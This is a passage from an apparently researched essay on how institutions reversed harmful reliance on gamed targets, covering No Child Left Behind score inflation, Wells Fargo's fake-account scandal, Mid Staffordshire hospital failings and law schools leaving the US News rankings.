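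Scores on the states' own tests also rose faster than learning, which education researchers call score inflation. Teachers can cause it without cheating by having pupils practise the kinds of question that come up every year, and states can add to it by making the test easier to pass. In New York, the share of eighth-graders who were proficient in mathematics on the state's test rose from 59% in 2007 to 80% in 2009, while the national assessment showed no significant change. The state then raised its pass marks, and the share of pupils in grades 3 to 8 who were proficient in mathematics fell from 86% in 2009 to 61% in 2010. The higher pass marks, rather than a loss of learning, probably explain most of that fall.

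Some teachers cheated. The best evidence comes from Chicago, which had introduced its own penalties for low scores in the 1990s. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) searched for classes whose scores jumped and then fell back, and whose answer sheets contained suspicious patterns, such as identical runs of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how many cheated. Their earlier estimate, described in The Chicago Reporter, was about 2%. By that estimate, cheating accounted for no more than a tenth of the city's score gains, so most of any score inflation had other causes.

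Chicago's school district then let Jacob and Levitt choose more than a hundred classrooms for a retest in 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classes they had marked as suspicious, while classes with large gains but normal answer sheets kept their gains. The retest showed that a district willing to investigate could tell good teaching from cheating. Atlanta's school leaders were less willing, and it took newspaper reporters and a state investigation to establish in 2011 that 178 educators in 44 schools had been involved in cheating.

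### From warning to repeal

Researchers had described the main problem before Congress voted. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state's test, which carried rewards and penalties, but had not risen on the national assessment. In October 2000 Stephen Klein and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, found a similar gap in Texas, where Bush was governor. The Texas system was a model for the federal law.

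In 2003 the testing expert Robert Linn calculated that, at the recent rate of improvement, it would take 57 years for every fourth-grader to reach the national assessment's proficiency standard in mathematics. States could meet the 100% target by 2014 only if they set a much lower standard, and a federal comparison found that fifteen states lowered at least one of their standards between 2005 and 2007.

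Congress was due to renew the law in 2007 but couldn't agree on how. Many Republicans wanted the federal government out of school policy. Many Democrats disliked the penalties, but civil rights groups feared that without penalties schools would go back to ignoring poor and minority pupils. The old law stayed in force and its targets kept rising. In March 2011 the education secretary, Arne Duncan, warned that 82% of schools might miss that year's targets. About half missed them, which was still too many for the label to identify the schools that most needed help.

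From 2012, without waiting for Congress, Duncan's department excused more than forty states from the 100% target and the sequence of penalties, provided that they adopted more demanding standards, concentrated on their weakest schools and judged teachers partly by their pupils' test scores. The waivers eased the pressure on schools, but the last condition increased it on individual teachers. Washington State's legislature would not require the use of state test scores to judge teachers, so the state lost its waiver in 2014 and had to tell parents at nearly nine in ten of its schools that their school was failing.

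New York had accepted the condition, and in the spring of 2015 it passed a law under which test results could count for about half of a teacher's evaluation. That April the families of about 200,000 pupils refused the tests, around a fifth of those eligible and several times the share of the year before. The leader of the state teachers' union encouraged the refusals. They broke the 95% rule, but the federal government withheld no money. In December the state's education board suspended the use of these scores in evaluating teachers.

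The boycott therefore worked within New York, though not everybody had the same leverage. The pupils who refused were less likely to be poor than those who took the tests. The boycott also weakened the evidence, because a district learns less about its schools from test scores when a fifth of the pupils are missing. It probably had less influence on the change in federal law, which governors, teachers' unions and large majorities in both parties supported by 2015.

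President Barack Obama signed the replacement, the Every Student Succeeds Act, on 10 December 2015. It ended the federal targets and penalties but kept the measurement:

| | No Child Left Behind | Every Student Succeeds Act |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reading and mathematics tests | Grades 3–8 and once in high school | The same |
| Public results for each group of pupils | Required | Required |
| Goal | Every pupil proficient by 2014 | States set their own goals |
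| Schools picked out for improvement | Schools that repeatedly missed the yearly target | The lowest-performing 5% of schools receiving federal aid, high schools that graduate fewer than about two-thirds of their pupils, and schools where particular groups do badly |
| Remedy | A federal sequence of penalties | Chosen by districts and states |
| Test-based evaluation of teachers | A condition of the waivers | No federal requirement |

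### What made the correction possible

This case is evidence that a drift toward measurable proxies can be reversed. The country had a trusted independent measure, which researchers used to expose inflated scores. Legislators had the power to change the law, and most of the people it annoyed could vote. States had run their own schools before 2002 and still employed people who knew how, so an alternative was easy to find and nothing had to be rebuilt before the penalties could end.

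Politicians acted against No Child Left Behind when popular schools began to be labeled failures for missing its impossible target of 100% proficiency, which gave almost everyone a reason to want the law gone. Score inflation and lost science lessons had not been enough by themselves. A less absurd proxy can be harder to remove. If Congress had asked for 80% proficiency, states could have kept most schools above the line with easier tests, and the law might have lasted longer while teaching drifted just as far.

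The repair was also slow. The new law came seventeen years after the Kentucky study and twelve years after Linn's calculation. A child who entered kindergarten in the autumn of 2002 would normally have finished high school six months before Obama signed it. Most of the delay came from disagreement in Congress rather than a lack of understanding, which fits what Clarke says about politics postponing repair, but this case is not an example of his claim that dependence can make repair impossible.

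### Whether classrooms recovered

Abolishing a penalty does not automatically restore the time teachers used to spend on science. In the National Survey of Science and Mathematics Education, teachers of pupils up to grade 3 reported spending an average of 19 minutes a day on science and 16 on social studies in 2012, and 18 and 16 minutes in 2018. They spent about an hour and a half on reading in both years. Older elementary pupils got about three minutes more science a day in 2018 than in 2012, and no more social studies.

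Two other explanations fit this pattern at least as well as hysteresis. First, the survey came soon after the change. The states' new rating systems only took effect in the 2017–18 school year, and teachers may have needed longer to alter their timetables. Second, schools still had to test reading and mathematics every year and publish the results, and states still used those results in their ratings. A school that continued to favour those subjects in 2018 may have been responding sensibly to its incentives.

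The reversal succeeded as a change in law. The federal government restored its own freedom to choose a different policy, and states regained some of theirs, but there is little sign that pupils regained the lost lessons.

### The dispute over falling scores

Whether the repair was even an improvement is a matter of dispute, because scores on the national assessment stopped rising at about the time the federal government relaxed the pressure. These are the national averages:

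| | 2013 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade mathematics | 242 | 241 | 237 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | 285 | 282 | 274 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 222 | 220 | 215 |
| Eighth-grade reading | 268 | 263 | 258 |

Chad Aldeman, an education analyst who once worked in Duncan's department, is among those who think that weaker accountability contributed. The waivers began in 2012, just before the decline. The lowest-scoring pupils, whom the old law had forced schools to worry about, have lost the most ground. Dee and Jacob had found gains among low achievers when the pressure was introduced, so losses after it eased would not be surprising.

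The pattern of the decline fits this explanation poorly. Dee and Jacob found their largest effect in fourth-grade mathematics, a gain of 0.23 standard deviations, or six or seven points on the national assessment. If easing the pressure had undone that gain, fourth-grade mathematics should have fallen most. Before the pandemic it fell by one point, less than any other score in the table. Reading fell further, although Dee and Jacob had found no sign that the pressure had raised fourth-grade reading. Defenders of accountability can answer that an average does not show what happened to the weakest pupils, and that schools may have kept better ways of teaching mathematics after the threat had gone. Both points are fair, but they establish weaker accountability only as a possible contributor to the decline.

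Other factors may explain the fall in scores. Many states cut school budgets after the 2008 recession, smartphones spread among teenagers in the same years, and the pandemic accounts for much of the fall after 2019. Nat Malkus of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has pointed out that American adults also did worse on tests of basic skills over a similar period. Most of them had left school before the first waiver, so school policy cannot explain their decline.

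Studies of the waivers disagree. Schools that Kentucky singled out for improvement under its waiver made clear gains, while research on similar schools in Louisiana found none. What a state did with its struggling schools may have mattered more than how severe the federal rules were. If accountability did help the weakest pupils, though, the reform replaced one harm with another, which fell on those pupils rather than on the people who had campaigned hardest against the first.

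### The law in late 2026

The Every Student Succeeds Act is still in force, although Congress authorised its programmes only until 2020 and has not renewed it. The Trump administration wants to close the Education Department, which only Congress can do, and has invited states to ask for exemptions. By 30 October 2026 it had approved broad waivers for eight states (department announcement in The Highland County Press, *US Department of Education approves Ohio’s Returning Education to the States waiver*). A separate programme lets approved states excuse their districts from some federal rules. The number of states with that authority rose from 22 in August (Sequeira, 2026, *Education Department hands more states, including Kansas, flexibility with federal dollars*) to a record 30 by December (Klein, 2026, *Ed. Dept. Has Now Granted 30 States Some Federal Funding Flexibility*).

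Most of this flexibility concerns how states spend federal money, but Indiana's waiver, approved in June, was the first from this administration to change how a state rates its schools. The 2015 law requires states to give academic results such as test scores and graduation rates "much greater weight" than other indicators. In a letter, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) lifted that rule for Indiana's high schools. *Trump Admin. Issues Broadest Waiver Yet on School Accountability, Funding* (Stone and Sawchuk, 2026) reports that graduation will count for 10% of a school's rating and standardised tests for another 10%. The other 80% can come from things like advanced courses, tests in biology and government, and workplace credentials.

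One could call this a correction, since high schools will gain less by drilling pupils in two subjects. The department argues that many of the other indicators are academic too. But a wider choice of indicators gives schools more ways to look good, and EdTrust objects in *Approval of Indiana Waiver Abandons Federal K-12 Education Law* (2026) that the new ratings will mask how pupils are doing. EdTrust campaigns for strong federal accountability, so its opposition is unsurprising, but researchers could test its objection by comparing the new ratings with results on an outside exam.

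The federal government has so far been more protective of the tests themselves. In August 2025 Oklahoma's schools superintendent, Ryan Walters, announced that the state would drop its annual reading and mathematics tests and let each district buy its own from private companies. Schultz (2025), in *The Future of Annual State Testing Is in the Trump Admin.’s Hands*, reported warnings that the state would lose reliable, uniform data on its schools. Walters resigned the next month, and his successor shelved the plan. KGOU's *Oklahoma state testing to ‘proceed as normal’ in public schools* (2025) reported that Walters's office had apparently never sent the plan to Washington, and that the first Trump administration had rejected a similar idea from Arizona in 2018.

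A year later, in October 2026, Oklahoma's education board imposed new penalties on 59 school districts, including the three largest, downgrading their accreditation because of poor reading and mathematics scores, as Martinez-Keel (2026) reported in *New accreditation rule downgrades dozens of Oklahoma districts for academics*. The board had these scores because pupils were still taking the tests that Walters had tried to abolish.

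## Reversal after scandal at Wells Fargo and Mid Staffordshire

Congress replaced No Child Left Behind without any single shocking event because the law had annoyed so many schools, parents and politicians. Targets inside a company or a hospital attract less attention, and outsiders may learn of the harm only through a scandal. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, sales targets led employees to open accounts customers had not asked for. At the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England, managers pursued financial and waiting-time targets while patients went without basic care. Both institutions changed course only after years of complaints.

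### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

From 1998 Wells Fargo relied increasingly on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Someone who keeps a checking account, a savings account and a credit card at one bank probably finds that bank useful, so the number of products per household was a reasonable proxy for good service. The bank reported this number to investors for years. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report* says the bank persuaded each retail customer to buy almost six products on average.

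Managers turned the proxy into daily targets. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, describes yearly sales plans that leaders expected only half the regions to meet. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who cheated mostly blamed pressure from their managers rather than the bonuses, and many believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals.

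In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020, Wells Fargo admitted that employees had forged signatures, ordered credit cards in customers' names and created PINs for debit cards that customers did not know they had. Employees also talked customers into opening duplicate accounts they did not need.

Wells Fargo had tried to improve its measures. After cheating increased in 2002, it began to track the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum, since people seldom put money into an account they don't want. The share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which was an accurate warning. But from 2010 the bank also tied district managers' bonuses to this share, and employees learned to raise it by briefly moving a customer's money into the new account. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay just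 above the required 87.5%, because insisting that customers fund every account would reduce sales.

Employees also entered false phone numbers and email addresses for some customers, partly to keep the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching them. The good survey results reassured John Stumpf, the chief executive. Employees had therefore corrupted two of the measures that might have exposed their gaming.

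False accounts also made the next year's targets harder to meet. The bank wanted sales to grow every year and rarely subtracted the false accounts from the previous year's total, so honest employees had to beat inflated figures. Gaming therefore led to more gaming, a feedback loop like the one in the murky lake, but this one would largely stop if the bank dropped the targets.

### From internal warnings to the end of sales goals

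Leaders of the branch division knew about the gaming by 2002, when the bank fired a group of employees in Fort Collins, Colorado. Internal investigators had recorded 63 cases in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. In August 2004 one of their managers wrote a report explaining that employees felt they could not meet their goals honestly and were afraid of being fired. Two other banks had to dismiss far fewer people for gaming after revising their incentives, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or dropping its sales goals. The report went to the chief auditor and several others, but the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo found no evidence that anyone passed it further up.

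So someone at the bank had identified the cause and a workable alternative twelve years before the goals ended. The people who understood the problem had too little power over those who could fix it. Regional leaders were complaining regularly by 2012, but Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, would not make fundamental changes. In 2013 Stumpf learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's employees a year for such violations. He took this as a sign that the vast majority were behaving well, although the figure covered only employees the bank had caught.

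According to American Banker, the public exposure began in October 2013, when a recently fired employee contacted the *Los Angeles Times*. The reporter Scott Reckard then interviewed about three dozen current and former employees for an investigation published that December. Afterwards, more than 70 other current and former employees and 19 customers contacted the paper, many with similar stories, according to its article *Times investigation of Wells Fargo culture provokes strong reaction* (2013).

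The bank first responded by slowing the growth of its sales goals, and over the next two years employees reported fewer cases and customers funded more of their new accounts. But in December 2013 two senior executives paused the bank's monitoring for faked funding. They later testified that they did not want to keep firing people without understanding why they cheated. The bank resumed monitoring in July 2014 with looser thresholds, and regulators later concluded that the monitoring caught only "the worst of the worst offenders".

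The newspaper could embarrass the bank but not force it to hand over records. In May 2015 the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank (WVTF, *LA Lawsuit Alleges Wells Fargo Engaged In Fraudulent Conduct*, 2015), and federal regulators increased their scrutiny. Even then, when a committee of the board asked for the total number of dismissals, managers reported only 230, although the division had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone.

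The bank settled on 8 September 2016. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016) fined it $100 million, another federal regulator fined it $35 million, and it paid Los Angeles $50 million. The directors learned from the settlement that the bank had fired about 5,300 people for sales violations since 2011. Five days later the bank announced it would abolish product sales goals in its branches, and Stumpf resigned in October.

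Consultants had estimated how many accounts were false, and the bank then had them search a longer period. Wells Fargo (2017) published both results:

| | First review | Expanded review |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened | May 2011 to mid-2015 | January 2009 to September 2016 |
| Accounts examined | 93.5 million | More than 165 million |
| Potentially unauthorised | 2.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Of these, accounts that incurred fees | 130,000 | 190,000 |

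Nobody knows the true number. The consultants looked for suspicious patterns of use, so they probably counted some accounts that customers had opened willingly and then ignored. But the expanded review did not cover 2002 to 2008, when employees were already cheating, and was not designed to count accounts that customers had agreed to but did not need.

Wells Fargo agreed to a $142 million settlement with customers in 2017 and paid $3 billion in 2020 to end criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, $500 million of that was set aside for investors, whom the bank had misled about its cross-selling figures.

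The strongest pressure may have come from a limit on growth. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its oversight of risks. A large bank can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but this penalty would remain until the bank fixed the problem. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap in June 2025 and ended the rest of the order the following March, noting that the repair work had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Wells Fargo had announced the end of its sales goals within days, but it took years to satisfy regulators that it could detect future problems.

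### Care at Mid Staffordshire

The Mid Staffordshire trust ran hospitals in Stafford and Cannock, in the English Midlands. In 2005 its board decided to seek foundation status, which gives a trust more independence from central government. *NHS standards* (Bidgood, 2013) explains that applicants had to show that their finances were stable and that they met clinical targets, including those for waiting times. One national target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours of arrival.

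Both tests were sensible proxies, since a bankrupt hospital cannot treat people well and long waits are dangerous. But the trust set out to save £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 posts, although it was already short of nurses. It won foundation status in February 2008.

The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated the quality of care in England, began an investigation the next month and published its findings in March 2009. Receptionists without medical training had been deciding which emergency patients were most urgent. As patients approached the four-hour limit, staff sometimes moved them to another unit where nobody monitored them properly, or called doctors away from seriously ill people to deal with minor cases. These actions could improve the waiting-time figure while making care worse.

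The government asked Robert Francis, a barrister, to investigate. His first report, in 2010, described patients left without food, water, pain relief or help to reach the toilet. His second inquiry, which reported in February 2013, examined why the organisations supervising the trust had not stopped this. According to XpertHR's *Mid Staffordshire public inquiry*, it found that the board had lost sight of patients while pursuing financial stability and foundation status.

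Targets were only part of the explanation, since most other hospitals facing the same targets did not treat patients this badly. In the letter to the health secretary that opens the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) report, Francis put most of the blame on a board that failed to listen to patients or correct poor care. HFMA's *The Francis report* quotes him as attributing that failure "in part" to the focus on national access targets and finances.

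The regional health authority and the Department of Health had a chance to notice the failings when they scrutinised the trust for its application. Local scrutiny committees and patient groups detected nothing systemic. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), the failings came to light partly through mortality rates but mainly through persistent complaints from patients and those close to them. Julie Bailey, whose mother died at Stafford in November 2007, founded the best-known campaign group, Cure the NHS.

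### The dispute over excess deaths

The mortality figures came from a ratio that compares the deaths in a hospital with the number that would be expected if its patients died at the national rate for people of similar age and illness:

ratio = 100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

In 2007 Dr Foster, a health data company, published a mortality ratio of 127 for the Mid Staffordshire trust, meaning 27% more deaths than expected. The trust's managers blamed the way its clerks recorded illnesses. That was a poor reason to ignore a warning, but errors in the records can change the ratio. Suppose 1,270 patients die in a hospital where the statistical model predicts 1,000 deaths. The ratio is 127, with 270 excess deaths. If clerks left out some of the patients' other illnesses, and adding them raises the expected number to 1,150, the ratio falls to about 110 and the excess to 120, even though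 the patients and their care are the same.

Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 people had died needlessly at Mid Staffordshire. The range came from a draft of the Healthcare Commission's report, and the commission left it out of the final version. Francis warned in 2010 that the mortality ratio could not show how many deaths poor care had caused. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) still repeated the larger figure on the day of his second report.

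In 2015 Helen Hogan and colleagues published a review of 3,400 deaths at 34 English trusts. Doctors who read the patients' records judged 3.6% of the deaths avoidable, and trusts with higher mortality ratios did not have significantly more avoidable deaths. Brian Jarman, who developed the ratio, has defended it as a prompt for further investigation. It helped lead investigators to bad care at Stafford, but the difference between observed and expected deaths is not a count of patients who died because of bad care.

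### What made the reversals possible

In both cases, some people knew without statistics that something was wrong, and they could describe what had happened to them. Wells Fargo customers received credit cards they had never requested, and at Mid Staffordshire, relatives watched patients suffer on the wards.

These people succeeded once investigators with legal powers helped them, whereas earlier warnings had gone to managers who could ignore them. The city attorney could take Wells Fargo to court, and federal regulators could demand its records and restrict its business. The Healthcare Commission could inspect the hospital, and Francis held his second inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, which let him compel witnesses to give evidence.

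Reversal was also possible because the work could be done another way. Wells Fargo introduced bonuses based on customer service in January 2017, and its branches went on taking deposits and lending money. Stafford could hire nurses, and when the government dissolved the trust in 2014, two neighbouring trusts took over its hospitals. The takeover worked because the neighbours had not failed in the same way. If every hospital in the country had lost the ability to provide good care, an inquiry could have documented the loss, but nobody would have been able to reverse it.

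### What remained or returned

Wells Fargo abandoned the sales goals, replaced most of its directors and senior managers, and took control of risk and personnel away from the divisions. These changes may not have removed the temptation to push sales too hard. CWA, a union that organises workers at the bank, warns in *Wells Fargo Workers Raise Alarm on Toxic Sales Culture in New Report* that high-pressure selling is returning, citing employee surveys, internal documents and a rise in complaints. The union has an interest in criticising the bank, and its warning does not establish that employees are opening false accounts again. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), said that focused management, board oversight and strict supervision would all have to continue.

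In England the government strengthened hospital inspections and in 2014 required trusts to tell patients when care had seriously harmed them. But it kept the four-hour target, which a new government had already lowered from 98% to 95% in 2010. England's hospitals as a whole have not met the 95% target since 2015, and for March 2026 the government asked for only 78%.

The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the target reduced deaths among the patients it affected by about 14%, probably because they were treated sooner, although it also led doctors to admit more people. Abolishing it because of Stafford might therefore have led to more deaths elsewhere. After a scandal, better staffing and closer inspection may do more good than dropping the proxy.

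In September 2025 the health service in England began publishing league tables of its trusts. The tables combine waiting times and finances with other measures, including patient safety and staff surveys. A trust that runs a deficit cannot reach the top two groups, and the best performers can earn more freedom over how they operate. The Mid Staffordshire board had pursued much the same combination of short waits, sound finances and independence. The wider set of measures should make it harder for a trust to do well while neglecting patients, but the reward still gives managers a reason to make their figures look good.

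### The limits of scandal as a safeguard

Scandals depend on harm that somebody can identify, even if the financial loss is small. Only about 5% of the suspect accounts at Wells Fargo incurred fees, and the refunds for those averaged roughly $32. Until 2015, many people in the bank's control departments regarded the abuses as something like "victimless crimes". The fraud made them scandalous, because a customer whose signature had been forged could prove wrongdoing. Customers whom staff had talked into useless accounts had no such proof, and there is no official estimate of how many there were.

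Harm spread thinly can be much worse and still have no recognisable victims. Suppose a badly designed target raises the risk of death from 1.0% to 1.1% among a million hospital patients. An extra 1,000 people die, but 10,000 others would have died anyway, and no family can tell which group their relative belonged to. Christiano's scenario consists largely of losses like this, such as laws that work slightly less well each year. Investigators can find such losses only by comparing many cases using an independent measure.

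Famous scandals are a biased sample for judging how often institutions correct themselves. If a hundred institutions gamed their targets equally badly, and ten were exposed and then reformed, a historian who studied only those ten would find that correction always worked, when the real rate was one in ten. Wells Fargo and Mid Staffordshire show that exposure can lead to correction, but not how often exposure happens.

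Exposure depended partly on luck in both cases. A fired bank employee contacted a newspaper and a reporter returned the call, and bereaved relatives in Stafford kept campaigning when officials did not listen. An institution can also respond to a scandal by making the next one less likely to come out. American Banker reports that some people at Wells Fargo believed nobody would have gone to the newspaper if the bank had not had to fire the employees in Los Angeles. The bank's insurance against dishonest staff required the firings, and in April 2016 the bank's lawyers obtained an exception for cases that cost the bank $5,000 or less.

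The British government made one useful attempt to find cases without waiting for a scandal. In February 2013 it asked Bruce Keogh, the health service's medical director in England, to review 14 trusts with persistently high mortality figures. By July it had put 11 of them into special measures, which brought outside help and closer supervision. The review identified hospitals that needed help before their patients' families had to force a public inquiry, but it doesn't show how common serious failings were, because the trusts were not a random sample and inspectors looking for faults may find them more readily.

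## Reversal by withdrawal from the US News rankings

At Wells Fargo and Mid Staffordshire, people who wanted change eventually found an authority that could force it. American law schools had no such authority over the *US News & World Report* rankings, because no regulator tells a private publisher how to rank schools. They could complain or stop cooperating.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished these two responses in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice means staying with an organisation and trying to change it, and exit means leaving, as when a customer switches shops. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave, but if those who care most leave first, the complaints stop. Hirschman also noticed that some exits are incomplete. For example, parents who move their children to a private school still live among people educated in public schools.

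Law schools had objected to the US News rankings for decades. In the late 1990s, most of the country's law deans signed a letter urging applicants not to rely on them, but US News continued to publish them.

### How the rankings changed law schools

US News has ranked law schools every year since 1990. Until 2022, opinion surveys of legal academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of a school's score, according to TaxProf Blog's *Will U.S. News Refuse To Count Votes* (2023). Most of the rest came from entering students' grades and test scores, graduates' employment and the school's spending.

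The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than 200 people, including deans, admissions officers and students, for their 2016 book *Engines of Anxiety*. They found that law schools had reorganised much of their work around the US News formula. The formula used the median score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, so schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Improving a score below the median does not raise the median unless the score rises past it. Some schools steered applicants with weak scores into part-time programmes, which US News did not count at the time.

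Spending per student also raised a school's rank, whatever the money bought. The University of Illinois once reported its legal databases at their market value of about $8.8 million, some eighty times what it paid for them. Schools mailed glossy brochures to the people who answered the opinion surveys. Careers office staff spent less time advising students and more time tracking down graduates to record that they had jobs. Some schools briefly hired their own unemployed graduates.

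Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* found that rank influenced where students applied and enrolled. A school that fell in the rankings would attract weaker applicants, whose scores would lower its rank further, so even deans who thought the ranks were worthless had to care about them.

Any school that withdrew on its own could expect to fall in the rankings and lose applicants to rivals that stayed in. Reed College in Oregon stopped sending data for the undergraduate rankings in 1995. US News ranked it anyway, and Reed fell from the second quarter of its category to the bottom quarter. Reed survived, but few colleges followed.

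### The schools that left

Yale Law School had less to fear because it had ranked first every year. On 16 November 2022 its dean, Heather Gerken, announced that it would stop taking part. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report*, Gerken (2022) called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and wrote that some improvements to the school had lowered its scores. Harvard Law School withdrew the same day.

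ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* lists the main complaints of the schools that left. Test scores and grades made up 20% of the ranking, which encouraged schools to spend financial aid on high scorers. The debt measure ignored programmes that later forgive graduates' loans. US News also did not count graduates as employed if they held public-interest fellowships funded by their school. That rule stopped schools from improving their figures by hiring their own graduates, but it also penalised schools for funding real jobs.

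Harvard added that a school could lower its graduates' average debt either by giving more aid or by admitting richer students, and that applicants could not tell which it had done (statement reprinted in TaxProf Blog, 2022).

Other highly ranked schools followed within days. Of the fourteen law schools that traditionally lead the ranking, only Chicago and Cornell said they would continue participating, according to ABA Journal's *Last T14 law school announces stance on US News rankings*. Lower-ranked schools were more hesitant. When the ABA Journal polled law schools in January 2023, 25 of the 110 that replied said they would not submit data and 22 were undecided, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*.

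TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists 62 schools, including Cornell, that sent no data for the 2023 edition. Some of them may have skipped the survey for reasons other than protest.

The Harvard Crimson quotes William Treanor, the dean of Georgetown's law school, as saying that Gerken was "pulling out of a game that she wins every year". Having a top-ranked school leave first made it easier for others to follow. If a school in 90th place had gone first, people might have assumed it was embarrassed by its rank, and Yale and Harvard at the top would still have made the list look credible to employers.

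Harvard Medical School withdrew from the separate medical rankings in January 2023. Its dean, George Daley, wrote that his concerns were "more philosophical than methodological" (Harvard Medical School's *HMS Withdraws From U.S. News & World Report Rankings*). He thought no ranked list, however good its formula, could show which school would suit a particular student. Columbia, Stanford, Pennsylvania and Mount Sinai had followed by 24 January. Kudialis, in *Exodus Underscores Disdain for U.S. News Rankings*, put the total that spring at 15 or more medical schools.

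### Why US News could carry on

US News could rank law schools without their permission and mostly without data from them. The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, requires them to publish figures on admissions, bar exam results and graduates' jobs. The dean of UCLA's law school estimated in 2022 that 80% of the ranking's inputs were available without the schools' cooperation, and Leiter Reports' *A boycott of USNews.com will only succeed if most law schools* (2022) endorsed that figure. The 80% included the opinion surveys, which US News ran itself. Most of the other 20% was spending per student and graduates' debt, both of which US News later dropped. The schools that withdrew were therefore still ranked, so their exit was incomplete in Hirschman's sense.

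Public data can also be more trustworthy than the data schools submit. Columbia University admitted in September 2022 that it had reported incorrect figures for the undergraduate rankings, and it dropped from 2nd to 18th when US News used public sources instead (TaxProf Blog (2023)).

Yet US News did change the formula. After talking to more than 100 law schools, it promised to rely less on opinion surveys and more on graduates' outcomes, according to Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal*. The table compares the formula in use when the schools withdrew with the current one, whose weights TaxProf Blog lists.

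| Part of the score | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions of legal academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Opinions of lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Entering students' test scores and grades | 20% | 9% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 1% | 1% |
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 3% | 25% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% | – |
| Spending per student | 10% | – |
| Staffing and library measures | 3% | 7% |

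US News also began to give full credit for some school-funded fellowships, though Yale still stayed out. An admissions consultant told the Crimson that the schools had managed to "collectively bargain" over the formula. A few weeks of complaint backed by withdrawals achieved much more than years of complaint alone, which is how Hirschman expected exit and voice to work together.

The new formula is probably better, since passing the bar and finding work are closer to a law school's purpose than spending money is. But Derek Muller, a law professor who models the rankings, pointed out that it bunched schools together and made their ranks less stable (TaxProf Blog, *Did U.S. News Change Its Law School Rankings Methodology*, 2024). In a graduating class of 200, one more job raises the employment rate by half a percentage point. If twenty schools are within two points of each other, four more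 jobs can move a school past most of the others. In the 2026 edition, Miami and Louisville each rose 22 places in a year and Cleveland State fell 15.

Muller also thought the deans might regret losing the spending measure. While it counted, they could tell their universities that a bigger law school budget would mean a better rank.

The schools that left also lost some influence over the rankings. For the 2025 edition, US News threw out the ratings that academics at non-submitting schools had given to other schools, but still ranked those non-submitting schools on the ratings they received (Tipping the Scales' *Major Changes Across New US News Law School Ranking*).

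Withdrawal damaged the medical rankings more than the law rankings, because medical schools publish less data in a standard form. A fifth of the previous year's top 100 did not return the 2024 survey. US News listed these schools, including Harvard and Johns Hopkins, as unranked and sorted the others into tiers instead of numbering them. It also dropped the opinion surveys. TaxProf Blog (2024) quotes a report that attributes the tiers to the missing data, not to a belief at US News that tiers are better. A ranking without Harvard is less useful to applicants, so the medical schools had leverage that the law schools lacked.

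### Who uses the law school ranks in 2026

Law school participation in the US News survey has been recovering since 2023. The number of schools sending no data fell from 62 in the 2023 edition to 53 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to TaxProf Blog's list. For the April 2026 edition, 157 of the 198 accredited law schools answered the survey, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*.

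Fifteen of the schools that withheld data in 2023 were in the top 20 that year, and all of them except Vanderbilt were still withholding it two years later. Of the 17 that ranked between 21st and 100th, nine had resumed submitting it by then. This fits the idea that only a school with a secure reputation can comfortably refuse, although some of the nine may have returned because they were satisfied with the new formula.

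Rank still matters somewhat, even for the leaders. Stanford tied with Yale for first place from 2023 to 2025 and took it alone in 2026, when Yale shared second place with Chicago, which had never withdrawn from the rankings. The legal commentator David Lat argued that losing a single place can hurt a school's brand (Bloomberg Law's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* (2026)). Further down, Texas A&M's law school climbed from 46th to 22nd in four years while attracting prominent faculty and donors (Deese, *Texas A&M Law's rise turns Fort Worth into unlikely legal education boomtown* (2026)). The donors may have caused the climb or been attracted by it.

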